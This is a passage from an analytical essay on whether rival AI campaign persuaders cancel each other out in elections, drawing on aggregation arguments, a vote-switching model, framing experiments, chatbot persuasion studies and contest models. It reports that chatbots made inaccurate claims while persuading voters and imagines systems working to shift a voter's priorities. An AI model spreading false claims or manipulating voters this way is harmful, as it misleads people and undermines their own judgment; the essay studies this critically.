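Suppose that Baker would raise taxes to shorten hospital waiting lists and Adams would not. A debate might give the nurse a more accurate idea of how much the tax would cost her and how many weeks it would save her patients, questions that have right answers, at least in hindsight. But there may be no right answer about how many weeks of waiting are worth a hundred dollars of her money. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is a better judge of the question than the person deciding, and neither system knows better than the nurse how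 much she cares about the money and the waiting times. The two systems could correct each other until she had accurate estimates of both, and then spend the rest of the conversation trying to change her priorities.

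## Do equally strong persuaders cancel each other out?

An opponent can correct a false claim about waiting lists, but not a voter's view of how much waiting lists matter. On questions like that, the defence of balanced competition must rely on its third step, in which the remaining biases offset each other. Whether they do so within each voter's mind or only across the electorate, the vote count should be the same as if neither side had campaigned.

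The claim that competing persuaders cancel each other out requires them to have equal effects on voters. Equal models and equal reach help only if they produce equal effects.

### The miracle of aggregation

Political economists call an older version of this reasoning the "miracle of aggregation". Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, explains it with an election in which 99% of voters know nothing and choose at random. Each candidate gets about half of the random votes, or 49.5% of the total, so a majority of the informed 1% decides the winner. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, whom Caplan quotes, attribute this to the law of large numbers, because independent random errors in opposite directions tend to offset each other. Similar averaging works well outside politics, as when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound.

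In Adams and Baker's state, 990,000 of the million voters would choose at random and 10,000 would be informed. If the informed voters prefer Adams by 60% to 40%, they give him a lead of 2,000 votes. The random votes won't split evenly, but the gap between the two candidates' random votes has a standard deviation of only about 1,000, so Adams wins about 98 times in 100.

Voters' errors cancel out only if they are unbiased, so that an ignorant voter is as likely to lean towards Adams as towards Baker. Caplan argues that real errors are biased. On economic policy, he finds that people tend to underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and few make the opposite mistake. *Majorities Against Utility* (Caplan, 2008) concludes that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel". Even a tiny bias can outweigh the informed vote. If 50.2% of the ignorant voters choose Baker,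 he leads among them by 3,960 votes, almost twice the lead that the informed voters gave Adams.

Errors must also be independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make others more likely to make the same one. Coordinated persuasion breaks this condition even when it favours neither side on average. Suppose the two AI systems are equally good, but luck decides which one finds the better argument in the last week. The lucky system uses it in every conversation that afternoon and wins 50.5% of the ignorant voters. Each campaign had the same chance of being lucky, so the errors are unbiased, but together they still move the result 9,900 votes in one direction. A larger electorate wouldn't help, because the swing would grow with it.

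Two opposing systems could still cancel out, but only if their large effects happened to be the same size. The miracle of aggregation doesn't depend on such a match, because it averages hundreds of thousands of small, unrelated errors.

### What equal persuasion does to a lead

A simple model illustrates what happens when the pushes do match. It is not an estimate of any real election. Before the campaign, Adams has a share *a* of the voters and Baker has the rest. Each side's AI then switches the same share *q* of the other side's supporters. Adams keeps the supporters whom Baker's system fails to switch and gains those whom his own system wins over:

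Adams's new share = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q

Subtracting Baker's new share from this gives a short rule:

new lead = (1 − 2q) × old lead

Suppose Adams begins with 520,000 supporters and Baker with 480,000, a lead of 4 percentage points.

| Share switched (q) | Voters Adams loses | Voters Adams gains | Adams's new lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 52,000 | 48,000 | 3.2 points |
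| 0.3 | 156,000 | 144,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 260,000 | 240,000 | 0 |

Equally strong persuaders only partly cancel each other out here. The candidate who was ahead still wins as long as q is below 0.5, but his lead shrinks because he has more supporters to lose, and the result reflects less of what people thought beforehand. At q = 0.3, 300,000 people vote differently and Adams wins by 16,000 votes instead of 40,000.

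The lead stays the same only if both systems switch equal numbers of people. Baker's system has more of the other side's supporters to work on, so it would have to be slightly less successful per voter than Adams's. "Equal effects" can therefore mean either equal numbers of switched voters or equal success rates, and a contest that is even by one measure is slightly lopsided by the other.

Repeating the process shrinks the lead further. If each system switches a tenth of the other side's current supporters in each of five rounds, Adams's lead falls from 4 points to 1.3. But if the effects of the early rounds wear off before election day, some of the original lead returns.

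Oddly, when q is above 0.5, the candidate who was behind wins in the model. If each system could convert everyone it spoke to, all of Adams's supporters would switch to Baker and all of Baker's would switch to Adams, so Baker would win by 4 points. This happens because each voter in the model hears only from the system trying to change their mind. In a real campaign, Adams's system would also try to persuade Adams's supporters to stay.

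### When one person hears both sides

Whether opposing messages offset each other within a single voter is a separate question, which political scientists studied long before campaigns had chatbots. They ran experiments on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, a campaign could frame a hospital plan as a matter of patient safety or taxpayers' money.

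Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people about government spending to help the poor. Some heard that it would give poor people a chance to get ahead, some heard that it might mean higher taxes, and some heard both. People who heard only one of these frames tended to shift towards its side, even when that conflicted with their general political outlook. People who heard both were more likely to choose the position that fitted their outlook. An experiment on whether to let an extremist group hold a rally found a similar pattern with free speech and public safety frames.

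This is some of the best evidence for the cancellation claim, because opposing frames let people fall back on their own values rather than just leaving them in the middle. That is close to what the independence test requires. But each frame was only about a sentence long, and nobody tried to change the values themselves. Adams's system could spend weeks persuading the nurse that she cares more about her mortgage than about her patients' waiting times.

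In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested frames on urban growth and on an extremist rally, after asking other people which arguments they found strong or weak. Two strong frames largely offset each other. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong one won, and repeating the weak one did little to help. A weak frame could even backfire and push people towards the strong one it was meant to counter. "Strong" here meant that people found the argument compelling, whether or not it was sound.

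Equally capable AI systems might avoid such mismatches, since each could find the most compelling argument for its side. But one side may have fewer good arguments, and a persuader can't always make up for that.

Timing also affects whether competing messages cancel each other out. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that they did when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message formed a more stable opinion and gave that message too much weight.

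Suppose that a conversation with either system moves the nurse 10 points towards its candidate on a scale of support, and that half of the effect fades in a month. If she talks to both systems on the same evening, the effects cancel. If she talks to Baker's system in early October and to Adams's the day before the election, 5 points of Baker's effect remain against 10 of Adams's. She then votes after a net push of 5 points towards Adams, even though the two systems are equally good and spent the same amount of time with her. Both campaigns would therefore want the last conversation, although an early one may be worth more with voters who think things through.

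### Two opposing chatbots

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment in which the same people talk to two opposing AI persuaders about a candidate or a policy. The experiments on AI debate presented people with both sides, but on questions of fact.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) comes closest to the missing test of whether equally strong persuaders cancel each other out, but its audience is a language model. The model read political debates from the website Debate.org. When it saw only one participant's arguments, it was most resistant to users from the radical right. It was still most resistant to them when it saw both sides, which suggests that it wasn't simply agreeing with whoever was speaking. A language model's bias can therefore survive a balanced presentation. People's original votes in those debates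 were spread much more evenly across the political spectrum, so a campaign that tests its arguments on simulated voters might misjudge what will persuade real ones.

Opposing systems could also make each other less persuasive without arguing about the issue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026), 2,144 people each discussed one of their own misconceptions about economic policy with ChatGPT over three rounds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Baker's system could therefore remind the nurse of who pays for Adams's system, and Adams's system could do the same to Baker's.

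In the switching model, such attacks would lower q on both sides, which preserves more of the original lead than two strong opposing persuaders would. At q = 0, Adams keeps all 4 points. But voters who stop listening to biased sources also miss those sources' accurate corrections. The people in DiGiuseppe's experiment began with misconceptions, and distrust helped them keep those misconceptions.

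### The same method for Harris and Trump

Even without an experiment on people who hear both sides, we can check whether similar chatbots have equal effects when they argue for rival candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this in three real elections.

About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, researchers randomly matched 2,306 people with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, knowing that it would try to persuade them. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts while tailoring its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

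In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times as large as that of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 national elections, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

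They also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so its figures combine the votes one chatbot gained for the candidate with those the other took away.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in share voting for the candidate (percentage points) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
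| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Similar chatbots had unequal effects, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. On the American preference scale, Harris's chatbot was more than twice as effective as Trump's. Their effects on vote choice were closer, and the uncertainty intervals for opposing chatbots overlap in all three countries, so chance could explain some or all of the vote-choice differences. The chatbot for the more left-leaning candidate had the larger estimated effect in the United States and Poland, but in Canada the chatbot for Poilievre, the Conservative, did.

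Chatbots can also win votes by getting a candidate's own supporters to turn out. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither had a detectable effect on whether the other side's supporters planned to vote. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised Trzaskowski supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the pro-Nawrocki chatbot, which had no clear effect on Nawrocki's own supporters. So two chatbots could cancel each other out in changing voters' preferences but not in raising turnout, or the reverse.

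The reasons for the differences are uncertain. Harris had become a candidate only that summer, so voters may have had less settled opinions of her than of Trump. The models may also have had better material for one side. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. These chatbots increased support for Poilievre by 2.5 points instead of 7.2, but the instruction made no clear difference to support for Carney. Restricting both campaigns' systems in the same way might therefore hurt one candidate much more than the other.

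In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although most claims were accurate. An AI model checked the claims, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, told Waldron that the difference matches a repeated finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate material than left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'" even when the models are told to be truthful.

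The more accurate chatbot did not consistently gain more support. In Canada, the less accurate one gained at least as much as its rival. Even if their effects on the vote count had cancelled perfectly there, Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot would still have heard more false claims than Poilievre supporters who talked to the pro-Carney one. The effects on votes can therefore cancel even when the competition fails the truth test.

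The experiment's design also relied on cancellation. Waldron reports that the researchers randomized the direction of persuasion so that the study would not shift opinion overall. This is a sensible precaution with a few thousand participants, but the two pushes appear to offset each other only partly in the United States, where they moved opinion by 3.9 and 1.51 points. A campaign that reached a million people with the same design could leave a noticeable net effect.

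These results roughly indicate q, at least for people who agree to a conversation. The 10-point shifts in Canada and Poland suggest a q of about 0.1 among opposition voters, which would reduce Adams's lead from 4 points to 3.2 if every voter had such a conversation. In the United States, support for each candidate rose by only one or two points after a conversation with that candidate's chatbot. A q of 0.02 would leave Adams with a lead of 3.8 points. Few voters answer campaign texts, so balanced AI persuasion probably changes leads even less at present. The effect predicted by the model becomes worrying only if systems grow much more persuasive or people talk to them much more often.

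### When rival parties take turns

The party that wins an election can prepare public opinion for the next one. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this with "elites", such as governing parties, that need majority support for their policies and can pay to change what the public wants.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to merge its rural hospitals. The governing party may want mergers in one term and oppose them in the next, as circumstances change. It receives a prize H whenever it gets the policy it wants. Moving public support by a distance x costs c(x), and the cost rises faster than the distance, because converting a few people is much easier than converting most of the population.

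If the party faces a hostile majority, it moves opinion just far enough to reach an even split, which lets it carry out its policy. It does this only if the cost is no more than the prize, H. The farthest it is willing to move opinion is its reach, Δ, defined by c(Δ) = H, where c(x) is the cost of moving opinion a distance x. If c(x) = r × x² and H = 1, then Δ = 1/√r, where a higher r means that persuasion is more costly.

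| Cost of persuasion (r) | Reach (Δ) | Majority too large to be worth overturning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | More than 70% |
| 6.25 | 0.4 | More than 90% |
| Below 4 | More than 0.5 | None |

When the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter, the reach doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Once r falls below 4, a party could profitably overturn even unanimous public opinion.

A party that governs without a rival has a reason to keep the public divided. Suppose 65% of people oppose hospital mergers and the party does too, but there is a 50% chance that it will want mergers next term. With r = 25, waiting until then and lowering opposition by 15 points would cost 0.56, or 0.28 on average. Lowering opposition by 5 points now would cost 0.06, and the remaining 10 points would cost 0.25 if the party needs them. The average total would then be 0.19, ignoring any discount for future costs.

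The party therefore spends less if it starts persuading people out of a view that it currently shares. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that lower persuasion costs make it move opinion towards that split faster. When the public is evenly split, a small shift in opinion can give either side a majority. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean how evenly people are split, whether or not they hate each other.

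Suppose the parties of Adams and Baker take turns in office and always want opposite policies. An even split in public opinion then becomes dangerous for Adams's party, because Baker's party can tip it next term at almost no cost. Adams's party may prefer to build a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost Baker's party as much as the policy is worth to it. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks".

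Suppose 60% of people support mergers. Adams's party is in office and wants them, and there is a 50% chance that it will still want them when Baker's party takes over. At r = 25, Adams's party needs 70% support for a semi-lock. Gaining the extra 10 points costs 0.25, and keeping the policy next term is worth 0.5 on average, so the party raises support to 70%. At r = 6.25, it needs 90% support. Gaining the extra 30 points would cost 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 benefit, so it leaves support at 60%. Baker's party can then lower support to 50% at a cost of only 0.06 whenever it wants to stop the mergers.

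Cheaper persuasion helps both parties equally in this example, but it still changes opinion. A majority that one party would have defended becomes one that the other can easily undo. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, large majorities can last permanently when persuasion is expensive. When it is very cheap, neither party can build a majority that deters the other, and opinion returns to an even split. At intermediate costs, rivalry can make the public either more or less divided, depending on where opinion starts and how predictable the parties' future aims are.

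The switching model also ends near an even split when persuasion is strong enough. In that model, two simultaneous campaigns shrink a lead because the leader has more supporters to lose. In Kunievsky's model, by contrast, parties keep opinion near the middle because little persuasion is needed to change the majority from there. In both models, the next majority is weaker evidence of what people would have wanted without the persuasion.

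In the model, both parties have equal tools, but only the party in office can use them to move opinion, whereas Adams's and Baker's campaigns would text the same voters in the same month. The parties also alternate on a fixed schedule, so a party gets its next term even if it loses public support. If losing support could keep it out of office, a governing party would be less willing to weaken a majority that agreed with it.

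In the model, opinion also stays where the last party left it. But in their 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect had disappeared when they surveyed participants again five to ten months later. If opinion drifts back that quickly, Adams's party would have to keep paying for persuasion to hold its 70%, and a semi-lock would be much harder to maintain across a four-year term.

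## Does stronger persuasion make small differences in resources decisive?

No two campaigns have exactly the same budget, reach and models. Suppose Adams can pay for 55 conversations for every 45 Baker can. As long as campaigns change few minds, that lead matters only in very close races. If AI systems changed many minds, the same lead might settle most elections. In that case, balanced competition would fail the equality test unless the balance was nearly perfect.

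### From evidence to a chance of winning

Economists study such rivalries with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each rival's probability of winning from the resources of both. Many of these formulas leave out the audience. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives two of them from the way an audience might weigh evidence. Its example is a court, but the first derivation also fits the nurse.

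1. Each campaign turns its resources into evidence. In the simplest case, 55 units of money produce evidence with a strength of 55.
2. The nurse takes the evidence at face value. She doesn't ask how the campaigns produced it or what they left out.
3. She compares the two sides by dividing the strength of Adams's evidence by the strength of Baker's, and raises the result to a power, m. This exponent is the decisiveness of the contest. Skaperdas and Vaidya borrow the power from research on perception, which found that people judge brightness and loudness in a similar way.
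4. She multiplies her starting odds on Adams by that number and chooses a candidate.

If she starts with even odds and picks each candidate with a probability equal to her belief in him, the result is what Skaperdas and Vaidya call the additive form, where A and B are the two sides' resources:

Adams's chance = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

| Decisiveness (m) | Adams's chance with 55% of the resources |
|---|---|
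| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

At a decisiveness of 1, Adams's chance equals his share of the resources. At 10, a modest lead makes him a strong favourite.

However, better AI on both sides does not automatically raise m. If both systems become twice as good at producing evidence, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does Adams's chance of winning. Skaperdas and Vaidya similarly point out that two litigants can both spend far more without changing either one's probability of winning.

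Decisiveness rises if resources come to matter more relative to everything the campaigns can't control. Suppose Adams has a 55:45 lead in resources in a race that would otherwise be a toss-up, and news and the economy give the final margin a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If his lead is worth half a point, he wins about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a decisiveness of roughly 1.3. If stronger AI makes the same lead worth 5 points, he wins about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a decisiveness of roughly 15. But stronger AI could also make the campaigns' luck matter more. If the effect of luck grew as fast as the value of Adams's lead, his chance of winning would stay at 57%.

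### Where the truth enters

Suppose Baker has the more accurate case but only 45% of the resources. How much his accuracy helps him at high decisiveness depends on where accuracy enters the formula.

The truth might give Baker's side a fixed bonus, such as doubling its weight after the nurse has compared the evidence. To offset this bonus, Adams must outspend Baker by 100% when decisiveness is 1, but by only about 15% when it is 5. This assumes that the bonus stays the same as decisiveness rises.

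In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, each dollar instead produces stronger evidence for the side with the truth. The exponent then magnifies the advantage of truth along with the advantage of money. If Baker gets twice as much evidence per dollar, Adams has to spend twice as much to match him, whatever the exponent.

| Decisiveness | Baker's chance if truth doubles his final weight | Baker's chance if truth doubles his evidence per dollar |
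|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

Greater decisiveness therefore harms the truth in one version and greatly helps it in the other. The hopeful version requires true evidence to be easier to produce or more convincing. That is plausible in a court that checks documents, but less so when an AI system can invent a bill number as easily as it can look one up. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasion. If truth multiplies Baker's evidence by 1 instead of 2, Baker gets no advantage from it, and a higher exponent magnifies only the difference in money.

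The exponent doesn't apply to the nurse's starting belief or to any bias in how she weighs the two sides. She began with a probability of 0.4 that Adams is the better candidate, or odds of 3 to 2 in Baker's favour. To bring her to even odds, Adams needs 50% more resources than Baker at a decisiveness of 1, but only about 8% more at a decisiveness of 5. High decisiveness therefore makes voters' beliefs before the campaign matter less.

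### A contest with a built-in limit

Skaperdas and Vaidya also derive a difference form, in which each campaign may or may not find a telling piece of evidence. Spending more makes a find more likely. If both campaigns find something, or neither does, the nurse's belief stays where it was. If only one does, her belief moves towards that side. When the two sides' evidence is equally forceful and the nurse sets the same bar for both:

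Adams's chance = ½ + (α/2) × (Adams's probability of a find − Baker's probability of a find)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how forceful a find is. Suppose Adams's money gives him a 0.55 probability of a find and Baker's gives him 0.45. Adams's chance of winning is then 0.51 if α is 0.2 and 0.54 if α is 0.8. In this form of the model, stronger persuasion on both sides helps Adams, who has more money, but with a 55:45 split his chance can never exceed 0.55.

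The side that is right should find good evidence more easily, so the truth affects each side's probability of a find. The nurse would introduce bias by demanding stronger proof from one side or being more impressed by one side's finds.

Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, point out that under this form even a heavily outspent side has some chance of winning. If α is 0.8, Baker wins at least one time in ten. They suggest that this suits elections, where some voters stay loyal whatever the campaigns spend. They also assume that each extra dollar raises the probability of a find by less than the one before.

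Stronger persuasion can also affect spending. When what their searches find becomes more persuasive for both sides, each campaign has more reason to pay for searching. Skaperdas and colleagues also found that a truthful side's advantage can grow because its money is more effective and it therefore chooses to spend more. That helps Baker only if he can raise the money.

Nobody has established which form describes an election with AI persuaders. The additive form fits a voter who compares everything the two sides tell her, while the difference form fits one who waits for a single damning fact.

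### When campaigns know each voter's mind

The nurse may always vote for the candidate she thinks is more likely to be better, rather than choosing at random. If the campaigns don't know her starting belief and consider every value equally likely, the additive form still gives their chances of winning her vote, but those chances now reflect only the campaigns' uncertainty about that belief.

Skaperdas and Vaidya show that if the campaigns know a voter starts with even odds, the one that produces more evidence is certain to win her vote, however small its lead. If she leans toward one campaign, the other needs a larger lead to win her, but the outcome is just as certain. At a decisiveness of 1, Adams wins the nurse if his evidence is more than 1.5 times as strong as Baker's, and otherwise he loses her.

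AI could bring real campaigns closer to this limit, although this is an inference from the model that no experiment has tested. A system that has talked to the nurse for twenty minutes can estimate her leanings much better than a campaign that knows only her age and district. A campaign using such a system could stop spending on voters it can't win and concentrate on those it can barely win. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar process across districts. Campaigns that want to win the most seats concentrate on the closest races, and what they learn from contacting voters there leads them to concentrate even more at the next election.

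A large electorate can also turn a 0.55 chance of winning one voter into a comfortable statewide victory. Suppose the starting beliefs of the million voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each campaign divides its resources equally among them. With 55% of the resources and a decisiveness of 1, Adams wins every voter whose initial belief in him is above 0.45, which gives him 55% of the vote. At a decisiveness of 5, the threshold falls to 0.27 and his share rises to 73%.

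But Baker needs only a majority, and detailed knowledge of voters can help him choose whom to target. If Adams spreads $550,000 evenly, he spends 55 cents per voter. Baker can spend his $450,000 on 510,000 promising voters, or about 88 cents each, and outspend Adams on every one. If Adams expected this, he would target his spending too, so both campaigns would have a reason to keep their targets secret. Knowing voters' minds therefore makes a small lead decisive for each voter but not necessarily for the whole election. It also makes good data a resource, and the poorer campaign could have the better data.

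### A small advantage in the switching model

In the model where each side's AI switches a share of the other side's supporters, if both AIs have the same success rate, the trailing candidate wins only when that rate is above one half.

Now suppose Baker starts with 48% and his AI is one-sixth more effective. If Adams's AI switches a share *q* of Baker's supporters, Baker's AI switches 7/6 × *q* of Adams's:

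Baker's new share = 0.48 × (1 − q) + 0.52 × (7/6) × q

Baker loses with 48.3% when q is 0.02 and with 49.3% when q is 0.1. He wins once Adams's AI switches more than about 16% of Baker's supporters, because Baker's own AI then brings in even more of Adams's. When q is 0.3, Baker wins with 51.8%.

The next table turns the question around and gives the advantage Baker needs to make up a deficit of 4 points.

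| Share of Baker's supporters that Adams's AI switches | Extra effectiveness Baker's AI needs to reach a tie |
|---|---|
| 2% | 185% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 5% |

When persuasion is weak, Baker would need a system almost three times as effective as Adams's, but when it is strong, he needs an advantage so small that both campaigns might miss it before the votes are counted. The extra effectiveness could come from a better model or from money, because a campaign that pays for its system to reach more people switches more of them, even if the system is no more persuasive in each conversation.

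Differences of this size between models already exist. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated effect of 18.7 percentage points, a fifth larger than the 15.6 points for GPT-5, the next most persuasive model. The estimates were uncertain enough that GPT-5 could have been the better persuader. These participants all initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. If votes changed as easily as their opinions did, and Baker used Claude while Adams used GPT-5, Baker would go from 48% of the vote to 50.2% and win.

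That calculation overstates the technology's effect because it assumes that every voter talks to the opposing system just before voting, and that people change their candidate as readily as their view on college tuition for immigrants. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot raised its candidate's support by only one or two points, and at that strength a one-sixth advantage has almost no effect.

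### Advertising leads in American elections

Television advertising offers decades of evidence on what happens when one side can afford more persuasion. But campaigns advertise most where they expect it to help, which makes the effect of the advertisements hard to isolate. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, avoided this problem by comparing neighbouring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets. Campaigns buy advertisements for a whole market, so people on either side of a market border see different numbers of advertisements for reasons that have little to do with their own county.

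In the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012, a candidate's margin improved by about half a percentage point when the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for that candidate than for the opponent. Total turnout hardly changed, but advertising changed which party's supporters voted. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that this shift could explain most of the effect, so the advertisements may have persuaded fewer people to switch candidates than the result suggests.

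In the last two months of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Cutting Obama's number to McCain's would have reduced Obama's lead by more than half a million votes, according to Spenkuch and Toniatti, but he would still have won easily.

The same kind of lead may have decided the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush ran twice as many advertisements in Florida as Al Gore. Pavlus's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* reports Spenkuch's estimate that equal advertising would have reduced Bush's margin against Gore by about two points and changed the winner. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimate that with no advertising, three states would have gone to the other party that year.

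Voters are easier to persuade in races for lower offices because they know less about the candidates. A study of television advertising from 2000 to 2018 by the political scientist Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors (discussed in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*) found the clearest effects in these races. Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, they attribute the effects mainly to changes in voters' views of the candidates rather than to turnout. Running 100 more advertisements than an opponent in a county raised a candidate's vote share by about 0.02 points in a presidential race and 0.06 to 0.09 points in a race for governor. At the rate for governor's races, Baker would have to run between 2,200 and 3,300 more advertisements than Adams in every county to make up his 4-point deficit.

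An advantage in resources can already decide an election, but only an extremely close one. Stronger persuasion would let it decide elections with wider margins. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, political advertising is realistically estimated to shift vote choice by less than one percentage point, while AI persuasion appears to have a much larger effect. A candidate whose 4-point lead is safe from advertisements might still lose to a rival with slightly better AI and enough voters willing to listen to it.

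### What it costs to change a vote

Getting voters into a conversation with an AI is expensive. Including that expense, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports a range of $48 to $75 from the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026.

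In the experiments, AI and a video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive, and about 5 percentage points of their effect on views about college tuition remained after five weeks. The researchers also tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the AI. Advertisements on Meta's platforms brought in 55 conversations for about $200. Conversations cost less when people were offered a dollar to talk, and least with a survey company's paid participants, at $2.39 each. Dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the effect remaining after five weeks, gives the cost per persuaded voter.

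The comparison with advertising depends heavily on how much of a video's effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment, since people at home may ignore a video that participants have to watch. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this, and the median answer was 14%. To be cautious, they used the lowest answer, 1%, which produced the figure of $100 per persuaded voter. With the median answer, advertising would cost only about $7. The researchers did not reduce the effect of the AI conversations, although people who came through Meta seemed less engaged than the survey participants.

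If only 14% of the AI's effect survived as well, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per voter. That assumption may be too harsh, because someone who chooses to have a conversation probably pays more attention to it than to a video they can't skip. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later experiments by Chen and colleagues found that newer models beat campaign advertisements. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI is the cheaper way to win votes, but they do show that running the AI is a small part of the expense. It cost about 5 cents per conversation, and in the first Meta campaign almost all of the remaining $3.63 was spent on getting someone to start talking.

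More money could not easily solve this problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If a million voters in Adams and Baker's state responded at the same rate, Baker would get about 8,800 conversations. If each conversation moved support by 5 percentage points on average, he would gain about 440 votes, but he has to switch 20,000 people to erase Adams's lead.

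### Could cheap AI help the poorer side?

AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* argues that conversational AI lowers the barrier to entry, so campaigns with little money may be at less of a disadvantage. Baker may be unable to afford a hundred trained canvassers, but at 5 cents per conversation he could offer every voter in the state a skilled AI persuader for $50,000. However, he could not make them talk to it, and once both campaigns can afford the AI, the richer one can still buy more attention.

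Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. On this view, a popular podcaster's endorsement matters more than having a model that is 20% more persuasive than its rival, and equally persuasive models would do little to balance a contest if one side had far greater reach.

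Diminishing returns are a better hope for the poorer side. Suppose a campaign must spend four times as much to double the strength of its evidence, so that strength grows with the square root of spending. This halves the effective decisiveness. An audience with a decisiveness of 2 then responds to money as if its decisiveness were 1, and Adams's 55% of the resources gives him a chance of 0.55 instead of 0.60. With AI, campaigns would first reach people who are glad to talk, and each later conversation would cost more. If both campaigns could afford to reach everyone willing to listen, Adams's extra money would not improve his chances.

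Spenkuch and Toniatti found roughly constant returns to television advertising over the range they studied, so an extra advertisement did about as much as an earlier one. Campaigns usually matched each other's advertising closely, which kept the richer side's lead small. AI conversations might reach diminishing returns sooner, because a voter has to take part in them, whereas a television advertisement can play in the background.

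Poorer parties can also gain more from being heard, since voters know less about them. *Leveling the Playing Field* argues that campaign advertising can help parties that aren't dominant. In Mexico, a reform that took effect in 2009 had the electoral authority allocate all broadcast campaign advertisements by a formula, which reduced inequalities in access. The argument is less encouraging for a small party that has to outbid a richer rival for airtime.

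The poorer side may not need equal reach if it has a fact that settles the matter. In the theorems on rival persuaders, either side can reveal the truth if it has the resources to produce decisive evidence that voters can check. One genuine hospital budget could help Baker more than thousands of extra conversations help Adams, provided voters see it.

These limits would weaken if people sought out political conversations with AI. Campaigns would no longer have to pay several dollars for each listener, and far more voters might hear from both sides. Adams's larger budget would matter less, but the contest would move towards the strong end of the switching model, where a 5% more effective AI can overturn a 4-point lead.

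## If the effects cancel in the count, is each voter's judgment intact?

Suppose Adams and Baker are balanced in every sense. Their systems are equally strong, reach the same voters and trick the same number of people into switching. A defender of AI campaigns could then argue as follows.

1. An election is legitimate if its result is the one voters would have produced without manipulation.
2. Equal manipulation by both sides leaves the result unchanged.
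3. An election with equal manipulation is therefore legitimate.

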